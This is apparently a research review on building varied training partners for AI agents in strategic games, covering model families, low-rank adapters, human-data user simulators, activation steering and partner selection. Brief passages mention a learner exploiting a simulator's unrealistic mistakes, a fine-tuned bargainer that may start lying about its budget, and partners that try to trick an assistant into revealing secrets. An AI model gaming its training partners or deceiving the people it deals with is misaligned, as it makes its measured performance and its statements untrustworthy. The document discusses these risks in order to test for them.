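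The score was almost the same whether two models' open-ended answers were close in meaning or far apart. Embedding distance between families is thus a poor guide to whether they will fail independently. Tieman and Markou had more success with a measure based on file compression:

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

*C*(*x*) is the compressed size of text *x*, and *xy* is *x* and *y* joined together. If *y* repeats patterns from *x*, joining them adds little to the compressed size and the distance is small. Tieman and Markou also scrambled the bytes in each text and removed the part of the distance that the scrambled versions could explain. Agreement on errors was 0.167 among the closest pairs by this measure and 0.086 among the most distant. The correlation between distance and agreement was modest (−0.22 after accounting for skill and meaning) but negative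 on all ten benchmarks.

Two other studies found strong correlations between models' numerical errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 among 15 small models estimating quantities, which fell to about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, so Kim and colleagues' family effect may not hold for every task.

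### Families in play

We can infer little from these results about how models will treat a partner. Unlike a test question with one right answer, a game may have several reasonable strategies, and the best choice depends on the other player. However, Ballestero and colleagues found fairly high agreement between different models on open questions, though less than between copies of one model.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Coordination scores fell between 0.62 and 0.85. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models also reacted differently to what the other player had just done, as these cooperation rates show:

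| Model | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude and Gemini look similar here, but Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the tenth and last round, while Claude Opus 4.6 did 57 percent of the time. Simplified versions of these habits show that the differences can matter for training. One of the games is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Split or Steal, where cooperating corresponds to splitting and defecting to stealing. One partner cooperates first and then copies the learner's last move. A second does the same until round ten, when it always defects. A third defects in every round.

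| Learner's policy | Copies | Copies, then defects in round 10 | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect only in round 10 | 32 | 28 | 1 |
| Defect in rounds 9 and 10 | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Always defect | 14 | 14 | 10 |

The best policy is different for each partner, so these partners add variety that a learner has to adapt to. The learner can recognize the third partner after one round. The first two behave alike until the last round, when it is too late to respond.

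This is the best evidence here that families can supply different strategies, but the frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one game per combination. Most of the smaller models also played one another, so the difference in opponents could explain part of the gap in overall cooperation. The paper also gives inconsistent totals, with 54,560 games for one part of the experiment and only 51,906 for the whole.

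The prompt's description of the other player can also create differences. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found that models vary greatly in how they respond to information about how similar they are to a partner. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that knowing they were playing a copy helped models match each other's actions but could hurt when they needed to choose different ones. An experimenter comparing families should therefore describe the learner to all of them in the same words.

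### How the game limits visible differences

*MINDGAMES* (2026) compared complete agents instead of bare models. It analyzed a competition in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divided troops among three battlefields. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, three players could talk before choosing whether to cooperate with each opponent. In Codenames, one teammate gave a one-word clue and a number, and the other guessed words on a board. In Secret Mafia, a hidden minority tried to eliminate the other players while everyone debated whom to vote out.

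The similarity audit covered finalists built on open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters. It embedded every response, averaged the vectors for each agent and measured the cosine similarity between agents. Every pair scored above 0.8 in the prisoner's dilemma, and similarity was also uniformly high in Codenames. In Colonel Blotto, the three best agents were similar, while weaker ones differed much more. Secret Mafia had the most variety, and its top four agents split into two groups even though an agent in one group had a similar rating to an agent in the other.

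The rules explain some of this pattern. A Codenames clue is one word and a number, so agents have little text in which to differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player makes two yes-or-no choices per round, which gives four possible actions and at most 2 bits of between-partner information in each situation. In Colonel Blotto, a player can divide all 20 troops among three battlefields in 231 ways, which could give up to 7.9 bits. But two opposite allocations look almost the same as text, so an embedding may miss the difference.

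An agent that defects only in retaliation and one that defects at random may use the same words equally often, which would make their average vectors similar. High similarity in this audit therefore doesn't show that the agents played alike, and low similarity in Secret Mafia could partly reflect differences in conversational style. It would be better to compare the agents' choices on matched histories and report the result as a share of the maximum the game allows.

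### Skill as a confound

The Colonel Blotto result may arise because good strategies are alike, or because weak agents make mistakes that set them apart. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) similarly found that DeepSeek models were steadier and more conservative than GPT models in a supply-chain game, but that this difference disappeared among the most capable models of each family. A population could therefore look varied only because some of its members play badly.

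In the final stage of *MINDGAMES*, at least one player broke a rule in 50.3 percent of Secret Mafia games, 38.6 percent of Codenames games and 8.5 percent of Colonel Blotto games. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors because the program replaced every invalid action with "cooperate", which makes confused agents look more cooperative than they are.

Mistakes also distort measures of skill. The top-ranked Secret Mafia agent in the small-model division made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but an opponent made one in 129. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with a normal length of 8 to 12. *MINDGAMES* suggests two warning signs: errors occur in more than about 30 percent of games, and the median game that ends early lasts less than half the expected length. When both occur, a high rank mostly shows that an agent survived other players' mistakes.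 The same problem could affect training, where a learner would earn rewards because its partners forfeit.

An experimenter can start by counting illegal moves separately and leaving them out of any measure of strategic variety. Legal moves can also come from misunderstandings, and these checks help to find them:

| Check | Strategic difference | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| List the legal moves and explain their effects | Difference remains | Difference shrinks |
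| Ask what each move would lead to | Answers are correct | Answers are often wrong |
| Change the payoffs so that one move is clearly best | Partner usually switches to it | Partner often does not |
| Rename and reorder the options | Same choice under its new name | Choice changes unpredictably |

The last check is the weakest, because renaming a signal changed how even capable models played Cat & Dog. Llama 3.3 70B is a good candidate for all four checks, because cooperating more often after a betrayal than after cooperation could be either an unusual strategy or a misreading of the game's history.

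It also helps to compare partners of similar skill, for example by grouping those that earn about the same score against a fixed set of opponents. Differences within a group are then less likely to come from competence. Weak partners can stay in the population, since they helped learners in Overcooked. But the population should also contain competent partners with different strategies, and the experimenter should record which partners are weak and which are competent.

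### More partners from the same family

Versions of the same model can differ as much as models from separate developers. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5 percent and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent. Cooperation by Google's Flash models rose instead, from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3. Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but these ranges suggest that the version also matters.

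Models of different sizes also behave differently. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its larger models about 70 percent. Skill usually changes with size too, so these partners need the checks above. A literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes more capable models as more deterministic, which is another reason to include some smaller or older ones.

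Post-training has not narrowed a base model's range of behavior, but a base model continues text instead of following instructions. To use one as a partner, the experimenter can write the game as a transcript containing the rules, two or three finished games, and the current game up to the partner's turn. If there are only a few legal moves, a program can compute the model's probability for each one and sample a move in proportion to these probabilities. The partner then makes only legal moves, but it may still play badly. It may also copy the strategies in the finished games.

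This works best in games with short, easily listed moves. In a long negotiation, a base model may lose track of its role or start writing the learner's lines, and much of its extra variety may come from errors. Affonso's models were all post-trained, so his results can't show whether base models also have a wider range of strategies. One or two base models are worth testing as candidates, but building most of a population from them would be risky.

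Another option is to change the software around a model. A partner's memory limits which strategies it can use. A partner that sees only the previous round can retaliate once, but it can't keep retaliating for the rest of the game. *MINDGAMES* compared the five best small-model entrants, and four of them used Qwen3-8B, so much of the difference between such agents must come from their training and software. But adding software doesn't always help. One team's agent won 25 percent of its games without a memory-and-deduction layer and 16.7 percent with it, until the team also fine-tuned the model. A new memory system can therefore change a partner's skill more than its strategy.

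### Choosing models and keeping them available

A practical selection could go as follows:

1. **Set aside one whole family for testing.** Do this before running any comparisons. The reserved family should not play in training, write persona prompts or judge the learner's games, since all of these could expose the learner to its habits.
2. **List candidates by origin.** Record each model's developer, base model, version, size and any known training on other models' outputs. Two fine-tuned models with different names may have the same base.
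3. **Check the licenses and terms of use.** Some providers forbid customers from using a model's outputs to develop competing models, and training a learner against a hosted partner may count. Open-weight licenses can also restrict commercial use.
4. **Estimate the cost of whole games.** With 10,000 games, 20 partner turns per game and an average of 2,000 tokens of transcript per turn, a partner must process 400 million tokens. At $0.50 per million that costs $200, and at $5 it costs $2,000, before counting the partner's own messages.
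5. **Run a small trial.** Give every affordable candidate the same histories and skill checks, and drop those that add neither a new strategy nor a useful level of skill.
6. **Fix the exact version.** Save the model identifier, prompt, sampling settings and software. For open weights, save the files and numerical precision as well. A general name such as "latest" may start pointing to a different model halfway through training.

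Providers can also withdraw hosted models, and saved transcripts cannot show how a withdrawn partner would respond to a new learner. Open-weight models are therefore safer for any partner that the experiment depends on, with hosted models as extras. *MINDGAMES* similarly released a frozen set of top-ranked small agents so that later agents can play the same opponents.

The experimenter should also compare the reserved family with the training families. If the reserved family makes nearly the same choices as a training partner on matched histories, it will not test the learner on unfamiliar behavior. The same applies if a training model learned from the reserved family's outputs. In either case, the experimenter should reserve a different family or keep both related families out of training.

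## Low-rank fine-tunes on one base model

An experimenter who chooses among model families is limited to the differences their developers happened to produce. With fine-tuning, the experimenter can aim for a particular difference. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the partner's strategy does not depend on a prompt whose effect may fade during a long episode. But keeping a separately fine-tuned copy of the model for each partner takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this memory use by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the originals frozen.

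### What an adapter adds

Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying vectors by large matrices of weights. For a weight matrix *W*, an adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so training changes only 131,072 numbers, or 0.78 percent of that total. The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, but it can change the output in only 16 independent directions. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires training proportionally more numbers.

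The server never has to build the combined matrix for each partner, because

$$(W+BA)x = Wx + B(Ax).$$

One shared copy of the base model computes *Wx* for every partner, and each partner's adapter adds its own small correction. Ten full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. One copy with ten adapters of 40 MB each takes 14.4 GB. Each game in progress still needs its own working memory, so the saving is proportionally smaller when many games run at once.

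Adapters can also train together. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) estimated that 200 training steps on one machine with eight GPUs would take 61 hours for one adapter, 80 for eight and 110 for sixteen, with each adapter receiving as many updates as if it were trained alone. Most of the time went to generating text with the shared base, which the server could do for several adapters at once.

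Adapter files are small enough that it is also practical to keep partly trained partners, which were very useful in Fictitious Co-Play. Twenty checkpoints of a 40 MB adapter take up 0.8 GB. This approach requires open weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning.

### Where the differences come from

Adapters with different names will still play alike unless something in their training pushes them apart. There are four main ways to do this:

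| Source of difference | Training method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of different players | Imitate one player or group | The players may differ more in wording than in strategy |
| Different rewards | Reinforcement learning, with a separate reward for each partner | The base model may never try the behavior that a reward favors |
| Character descriptions | Imitate games played with a persona prompt, but without showing the prompt | The adapter copies the prompt's failures too |
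| Separate roles | Train a team together, with one adapter per member | The members may work only with one another |

Training partners on different rewards gives the most direct control over the learner's best response. Suppose a bicycle buyer earns $70 minus the price it pays, or nothing if it walks away. It should learn to reject any price above $70. If the $70 is raised to $90, it should learn to pay up to $90, which changes the best price for the learner to ask. This works only if the seller the buyer faces in training sometimes asks for between $71 and $90. Otherwise, neither buyer gets practice with the prices they should treat differently.

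Training an adapter on games that a model played in character makes the model's behavior more permanent, but doesn't bring it closer to the character the model was told to play. For example, several of the Ludo models captured less often when told to be aggressive, and an adapter trained on their games would also learn to capture less often.

The easiest option is to use the same data and reward for every adapter and change only the random seed, but this may well produce near-duplicates. In ordinary population training, each network starts from its own random weights, so the partners differ before training. Adapters usually start with *B* set to zero, which makes *BA* zero, so every partner begins as an exact copy of the base model. The seed still affects which games a partner plays and which actions it samples. But if the base model takes the same action nearly every time, the sampled actions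 will be nearly the same for every seed.

### A shared default and a shared adapter

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, provide indirect evidence for this worry. They trained teams of small models in grid-based games and found two separate causes of sameness.

The first was the base model's default action. In the game Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard, and apples grow only while the river is fairly clean. An agent has to face the dirt before it fires its cleaning beam. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B fired the beam in 95.8 percent of 5,250 decisions and did nothing in the rest. It never turned to face the dirt, and the team collected no apples.

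Reinforcement learning on the same basic actions raised the beam's share to 98.4 percent. This training can reinforce only the actions a model tries. Mao and Perrault's method also scores each game relative to the others in its batch, so when every game earns zero, they all score the same. A new seed would start from the same model and probably run into the same problem.

To fix this, they used a program that offered each agent a menu of longer actions that were currently possible, such as cleaning the dirt at a given spot. The program worked out the individual steps. It also shuffled the menu's letters at every decision because models tend to favor the letter A.

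The second cause was having one adapter control the whole team. Suppose two agents score only when one cleans and the other eats. If both follow the same policy and clean with probability *p*, they succeed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. Two private adapters can succeed every time. A shared adapter could avoid this limit by using the agent's number, which the prompts included, but it did not learn to.

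The table gives average scores for the Qwen3-4B teams. In the third game, Commons Harvest, a patch stops growing apples once agents have eaten all the apples on it.

| Setup | Cleanup, apples | Overcooked, deliveries | Commons Harvest, apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu, no training | 0 | 0.20 | 76.63 |
| Private adapters, no menu | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Menu, one shared adapter | 0.10 | 2.25 | 90.44 |
| Menu, private adapters | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |

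With private adapters, the Cleanup team divided the work without instructions. Three agents ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one barely moved. All had the same base model and team reward, so adapters can develop different behavior from small chance differences in training when the task rewards a division of labor. Partners trained in separate runs have no such pressure to differ, because no run's reward depends on being different from the others. The result is less certain than it appears in the table, since each ablation used one training seed and Mao and Perrault checked the division of roles in only one run.

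In Overcooked, the team's score was a poor indicator of its variety. In a kitchen where either cook could make soup alone, one chose to load onions about 69 percent of the time while the other waited 72 percent of the time, though each could deliver soup when playing alone. A measure of action differences would count the idle cook as quite distinct from the busy one, but training with the idle cook would teach a learner little more than how to work alone. In a kitchen that forced the cooks to hand over ingredients, the team averaged 7.57 deliveries.

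Mao and Perrault report no games between agents from different training runs, so their adapters may be overfit to the teammates they trained with. Such overfitting is the main risk of building partners from separate roles.

### Teachers and students that evolve together

In *PopuLoRA*, four teacher adapters and four student adapters shared a frozen Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model. The teachers wrote Python problems in which students had to supply a program's input, its output or the function itself. A separate program ran the code to check the answers. Students earned points for correct solutions and lost them for wrong or badly formatted ones.

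Each student attempted a problem eight times. If it succeeded in a share ρ of those attempts, the teacher's reward was

$$R_{\text{teacher}}=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the problem was invalid}\\ 0 & \text{if } \rho=0\\ 1-\rho & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A teacher therefore earned the most, 0.875, for a problem the student solved once in eight tries, and nothing for an impossible one. A rating system tended to pair teachers and students of similar strength. Every ten steps, a program replaced the lowest-rated teacher and student with new adapters, made by adding noise to a higher-rated adapter or combining two higher-rated ones.

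The baseline was a single adapter that wrote problems and solved them itself. It received as much training as each member of the population, so the population received eight times as much in total. The baseline learned to write easy problems, which by step 100 included a function that only multiplied its input by three. The population's problems became more complex.

These are the average scores over three programming and seven math benchmarks, from Creus Castanyer and colleagues' detailed results:

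| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 38.8 |
| Single-adapter baseline | 42.3 |
| One teacher and one student | 44.9 and 45.4 |
| Four teachers and four students | 44.9 and 45.5 |

The one pair did as well as the four, so most of the gain seems to come from having a separate adapter judge each problem's difficulty. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also call this the primary driver. The gain is uncertain because the baseline's score has a reported spread of 3.2 points. They claim in the main text that every math benchmark improved, but in the detailed results the baseline leads on AIME 24 and GSM8K.

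The evidence that the population became varied is weaker still. Creus Castanyer and colleagues call the spread in scores within each role modest, and on one programming benchmark the four students' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Adapters with equal scores may still solve problems differently. The members' skill ratings did separate during training, and students did better against some teachers than others.

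The population's problems also covered a growing range of program structures, while the baseline's coverage leveled off early. But the population had four teachers writing problems at every step, so it would probably have covered more structures even if the teachers were identical. Like pooled entropy, coverage doesn't distinguish four specialists from four teachers that each write every kind of problem.

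The evolutionary step may even reduce variety, because it replaces the weakest members with descendants of the strongest and doesn't reward difference. Every type of new adapter recovered roughly its parents' performance within 10 to 20 updates. Creus Castanyer and colleagues wanted this recovery, but it also means that a changed copy may soon behave like the original. An experimenter who uses this method to build a partner population should save the discarded adapters.

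### Partners trained on human behavior

Transcripts of real people provide variety that no one has to invent. The two best experiments with such data fine-tuned all of a simulator's weights, so they show what human data can add but not whether a low-rank adapter would learn it.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant, each with a different simulated user. The reward, the judges and the starting assistant were the same every time. All four simulators used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

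- The first had a prompt telling it to play a human user.
- The second had the same prompt, but each conversation opened with a real person's message.
- The third added personas to this setup, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
- The fourth had learned to write users' messages from about 269,000 real conversations between people and chatbots.

On WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks taken from real conversations, the four trained assistants beat the original assistant in 55.4, 59.9, 61.3 and 68.4 percent of comparisons, in that order. Suh and colleagues also had 283 people write with two assistants side by side. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58.1 percent of the time. The assistant trained with the first simulator won 50.6 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. This study did not include the persona version.

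Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators not used in its training. The last row below is for a simulator fine-tuned on conversations from a different period and with different chatbots.

| Tested with | Trained with role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas added | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
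| Fine-tuned user | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistants score nearly the same in the first row because role-playing users are easy to satisfy. The last row is the fairest test of the four, although it still favors the assistant that trained with a similarly built simulator. Adding personas raised the score there by 2.1 points, and switching from personas to human data raised it by another 6.0.

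Using a larger fine-tuned simulator improved results on WildBench, with the win rate over the original assistant rising from 67.9 percent at 7 billion parameters to 75.0 percent at 32 billion, but using a larger role-playing simulator gave no significant improvement. This fits the idea that a stronger fine-tuned model captures more of the variety in human data, while a stronger role-playing model mainly writes more fluently.

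*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on an even larger collection of human conversations, then fine-tuned it on 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the simulator for acting out 13 behaviors found in those conversations, including judging answers by unstated criteria, adding requirements late and refusing to answer clarifying questions. A third of the reinforcement learning cases had no assigned behavior.

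Realistic difficulty matters because simulated customers can inflate an agent's success rate. In one test, a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6 percent of customer service tasks with real people as customers, and 82.4 to 84.4 percent with leading commercial models playing the customers. With simulators built for the purpose, including MIMESIS, its success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with people.

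Phan and colleagues froze the MIMESIS simulator and trained one learner with it and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. They then tested both learners in eight environments with nine user models that weren't used in training. The learner trained with MIMESIS scored 1.46 to 4.55 points higher with every user model and averaged 29.54, compared with 26.10 for the other learner. Training with GPT-5.5 gave no advantage even when its successor, GPT-5.6, played the user. A further method that turned the simulator's private thoughts into coaching notes raised the average to 31.09.

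Nine unfamiliar partners are a much better test than one, but all nine were models, so Suh and colleagues' study with people is stronger evidence that human data helps in actual use.

### Realism and variety

Both studies changed realism and variety together. People disagree, make typing mistakes and change their minds, so a simulator that imitates them well will also be more varied than a polite role-player. Suh and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuned simulator worked because it exposed the assistant to a wider range of behavior.

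Comparing their middle two simulators comes closest to separating the benefits, since both began with real messages and differed only in the personas. The 2.1-point gain suggests that variety helps even when it comes from crude instructions, but the two assistants were statistically tied when compared directly on WildBench. Phan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which handwritten instructions made simulated users exaggerate, so the personas may have made the users more varied but less realistic.

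A cleaner experiment would fine-tune one simulator on conversations from a narrow group of people and another on the same number of conversations from a broad group. Both would be realistic, but only the second would be varied. Comparing them with equally narrow and broad sets of invented characters would show how much realism and variety each contribute.

Each fine-tuned simulator is a single partner, but it can act like a population if it takes on one kind of user early in each conversation and stays consistent. Suh and colleagues' conversations opened with a real person's message, which may have prompted the simulator to continue in that person's style. An experimenter could get separate partners that can be measured and chosen by sorting the human transcripts by strategy and training an adapter on each group.

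Realism and variety conflict when the important partners are rare. One of Suh and colleagues' training runs used about 100,000 simulated conversations. If one real user in 10,000 tried to trick the assistant into revealing a secret, a perfectly realistic simulator would produce about ten such attempts in that run. A population for safety training needs many more such partners, but each should still behave believably.

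### Steering a model without training it

Activation steering changes a partner's behavior without fine-tuning the model. It alters the model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers that represent each token at each layer. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies this technique to strategic games.

For the bicycle buyer, an experimenter could record a layer's activations in games where the model bargains firmly and in games where it gives in. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector:

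$$v=\bar h_{\text{firm}}-\bar h_{\text{yielding}}.$$

During play, a program adds λ*v* to the layer's activations *h*. A positive λ should make the buyer firmer and a negative λ more yielding. For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, the vector has 1/32 as many numbers as the rank-16 adapter for a single matrix.

Applying the vector at a chosen strength λ requires access to the model's internals, which hosted services rarely give. With that access, producing partners at several strengths of one trait takes little compute, and the experimenter can change λ between games. But five values of λ may give five degrees of firmness instead of five strategies, and a very large value can make the text incoherent. The vector may also capture how firm buyers talk instead of what they pay, so the experimenter should measure the accepted prices at each strength.

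### Failures to test for

Adapters can inherit the base model's habits, as the cleaning beam shows. An experimenter can look for these by giving the same histories to every adapter and to the base model alone, then listing the sensible actions that none of them takes. Random legal play is a useful comparison because it can reach stages that a language model misses. In Mao and Perrault's work, a frozen language model exploring Overcooked never reached the stages of picking up dishes and delivering soup, but random play did. If an action is missing from every adapter, another seed probably won't supply it. The experimenter should change the training data, the reward or the available actions, or use a different base.

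Fine-tuning for one trait can also change others. In *PopuLoRA*, the rewards did not depend on length, but the population's responses grew to about 1,000 tokens while the baseline's shrank to about 250. The score may not reveal such changes. In Commons Harvest, untrained agents destroyed all six apple patches by about step 200, while the trained agents kept about 2.5 alive to the end, a much bigger change than their apple count suggests. Before training a tough bargainer, the experimenter should list the traits that should not change, such as honesty about its budget, politeness and message length. Measuring each one before and after training will show whether the partner has only become tougher or has also started to lie.

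The last failure is that fine-tuning can make a partner less competent. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator sometimes repeated its previous message, so their program detected repeats and resampled at a slightly higher temperature. It also struggled with long instructions, because it had been trained on short descriptions of what a user wanted. Counting repeated messages and illegal moves will catch some of these problems, and so will playing the partner against a few fixed opponents before and after training.

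Phan and colleagues add a useful check on whether a difficult partner's behavior makes sense in the scenario. For example, a customer can withhold an order number only if they have one.

A partner that passes these tests at the start may still fail later. Suh and colleagues warn that as the learner changes, it can lead conversations into situations absent from the simulator's training data, where the simulator behaves unrealistically and the learner can exploit its mistakes. The experimenter should repeat the competence tests on transcripts from the latest version of the learner and replace or retrain any partner that fails.

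## Selecting partners by behavior and filling the gaps

Combining model families, personas, sampling settings and adapters quickly produces dozens of candidate partners, but many will require the same response from the learner. The experimenter therefore has to group the candidates by behavior, decide how often the learner should meet each group, and look for behaviors that no candidate shows.

### From candidates to groups

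The whole procedure has five steps:

1. **Generate more candidates than the population needs.** Keep a record of each one's model, prompt and settings.
2. **Record their actions in matched situations.** Use the same matched histories for every candidate, and treat candidates that act alike throughout as duplicates.
3. **Group the rest by the response they call for.** Play each candidate against a fixed set of simple test policies, and put candidates together if the same test policy scores highest with them.
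4. **Keep competent members of each group.** Drop candidates that break rules or misread the game. Two or three members from different families are enough to keep the wording varied.
5. **Search for missing behaviors.** Look for sensible responses that no group calls for, and try to build a partner that would call for them.

Rahman and colleagues supply the theory behind the third step. They define a coverage set as a collection of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without its best response. A learner that can play every policy in that set and tell which one suits its partner can respond optimally to anyone, so a training population needs only one partner per policy. Nobody can list every possible partner in a realistic game, so their method looks for a fixed number of these policies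 and trains a partner for each.

Their method also requires each response to score higher with its own partner than with any other. An experimenter selecting from existing candidates should drop that requirement. In the bicycle sale, asking for $70 earns the same from the $70 and $90 buyers, so the pair would fail the requirement even though the two buyers call for different prices.

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang and colleagues choose test partners in a similar order. They train many candidates on rewards for different events, then select a subset by best-response diversity because common conventions would otherwise dominate the test. They add partly trained checkpoints only afterward, so that the selection doesn't count weak partners' mistakes as new strategies. They also limit how many events a reward can favor, to exclude unusual behavior, and every partner still earns the ordinary game reward,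 which discourages sabotage. A population for safety training, however, would need some of the partners that these limits exclude.

Suppose three model families, four personas and two temperatures give 24 bicycle buyers. The experimenter takes 20 saved negotiations, ends each one with each of five final prices ($50, $60, $70, $80 and $90), and samples every buyer's reply 20 times, for a total of 48,000 short replies. The sale ends with the reply, so these samples are enough to show which price earns the most from each buyer. In a longer game, the experimenter would have to play whole games with the test policies.

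Suppose the buyers fall into these groups:

| Best price to ask | Buyers |
|---|---|
| $70 | 14 |
| $90 | 4 |
| $60 | 3 |
| $80 | 2 |
| $50 | 1 |

### How often to draw each group

If the learner meets all 24 buyers equally often, it spends 58 percent of its episodes with the largest group. The effective number of groups, calculated from the entropy of their shares, is about 3.4. Drawing a group first and then a buyer within it gives each group 20 percent of the episodes. A compromise is drawing groups in proportion to the square root of their size.

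These choices can change what the learner does. Suppose the learner can't tell which group a buyer belongs to from the buyer's opening offer, so it has to ask everyone for the same price. The table shows the price it would learn under each rule and what that price would earn from two sets of real buyers.

| Sampling rule | Largest group | Smallest group | Effective groups | Price learned | Average if real buyers match the 24 | Average if the five kinds are equally common |
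|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every buyer equally | 58% | 4% | 3.4 | $70 | $58.33 | $42 |
| Square root of group size | 38% | 10% | 4.5 | $60 | $57.50 | $48 |
| Every group equally | 20% | 20% | 5 | $50 | $50 | $50 |

With equal weights, one odd buyer accounts for a fifth of the learner's practice, which makes the learner so cautious that it asks for $50. If the opening offers revealed the buyer's group, the learner could ask each buyer for the right price. Once it had learned to do so, equal weights would not hurt its results, and they would give it more practice with the rare groups.

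Rare groups should not get equal weight if the learner can't recognize them in time and adjusting to them would hurt its results with common partners. A group with only one partner needs checking before it gets extra weight. The experimenter can reword the partner's prompt slightly and sample it again on new histories, because behavior caused by the original wording may disappear. Partners that are incompetent or ruin every game should get little weight, even if they are unusual. Rare partners may need extra weight if they test safety behavior.

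The group sizes don't show how common each kind of partner will be in use. If the experimenter adds four more personas and the models ignore them, the largest group will grow even though the mix of real partners hasn't changed. If data about real partners exists, it is a better basis for the weights. Otherwise, the square-root rule is a reasonable starting point, though there is nothing special about the square root.

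### Searching for prompts by their results

If no candidate shows a behavior, writing more personas at random may not produce it. *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes PLAN-QD, a more systematic search that uses quality-diversity optimization. This method looks for many good solutions that differ in chosen ways instead of a single best one.

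They tested it in Steakhouse, a relative of Overcooked in which two cooks grill meat, chop onions, wash plates and serve dishes. Llama 3.1 70B played both cooks. At each decision, the model chose from a list of available actions, such as picking up a plate, and a conventional program worked out the steps to carry it out. The search kept an *archive*, a grid whose axes measured how the cooks divided the grilling, chopping and serving. Each cell could hold one pair of personality prompts.

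The search repeated this loop:

1. It picked a stored pair of prompts at random, or a neutral starting prompt if the archive was empty.
2. It picked a random direction on the grid, such as having the first cook grill more meat.
3. A language model rewrote the prompts to push play in that direction.
4. The new pair played four games, and the program took the median score and the median division of jobs.
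5. If the matching cell was empty or held a lower-scoring pair, the new pair took its place.

The program files each pair by what the cooks did, so a prompt that doesn't get more meat grilled isn't counted as a meat specialist. It can still fill another cell by accident. Each success also becomes a starting point, so the search can reach extreme behavior through several small changes.

The baseline prompted the same model for 100 pairs of random personalities, without axes or an archive. Both methods could test 100 pairs in each kitchen, with and without messages between the cooks. To measure coverage, Srikanth and colleagues took two measures of play at a time and counted how many cells each method filled. Averaged across the four kitchens and both message settings, PLAN-QD filled 27.4 percent of cells for the measures it was trying to vary, and the baseline filled 20.5 percent. For measures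 PLAN-QD was not trying to vary, the averages were 26.1 and 17.8 percent.

PLAN-QD did better than the baseline in every setting, but the baseline lacked both the named directions and the stored prompts, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. Each method also ran only one search per setting. A useful additional baseline would include the named directions but always start from the original prompt.

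Srikanth and colleagues also recruited 54 people to play in pairs, some of whom could talk over a video call. They compared how communication changed four measures of teamwork in people and in the language-model teams. The change went in the same direction for both in 12 of 16 comparisons, where chance would give eight on average. In the kitchen that forced the cooks to depend on each other, communication raised scores by 24.6 percent for people and 37.2 percent for the models.

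This is weak evidence that the models played like people. Communication made no significant difference to people's scores in any kitchen, so some of the directions the models matched may have been due to chance. The models could also match these directions without covering the same range of strategies as people. PLAN-QD did reproduce some extremes from the human data that plain prompting missed, such as a first cook who picked up much more meat than the second.

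The paper also reports a behavior missing from its human data, in which the second cook picked up much more meat than the first. But both cooks had equal access to everything in that kitchen, so this may be a division of work already in the human data, with the players swapped. In a symmetric game, the experimenter should count two behaviors as one if they differ only in which player takes which role.

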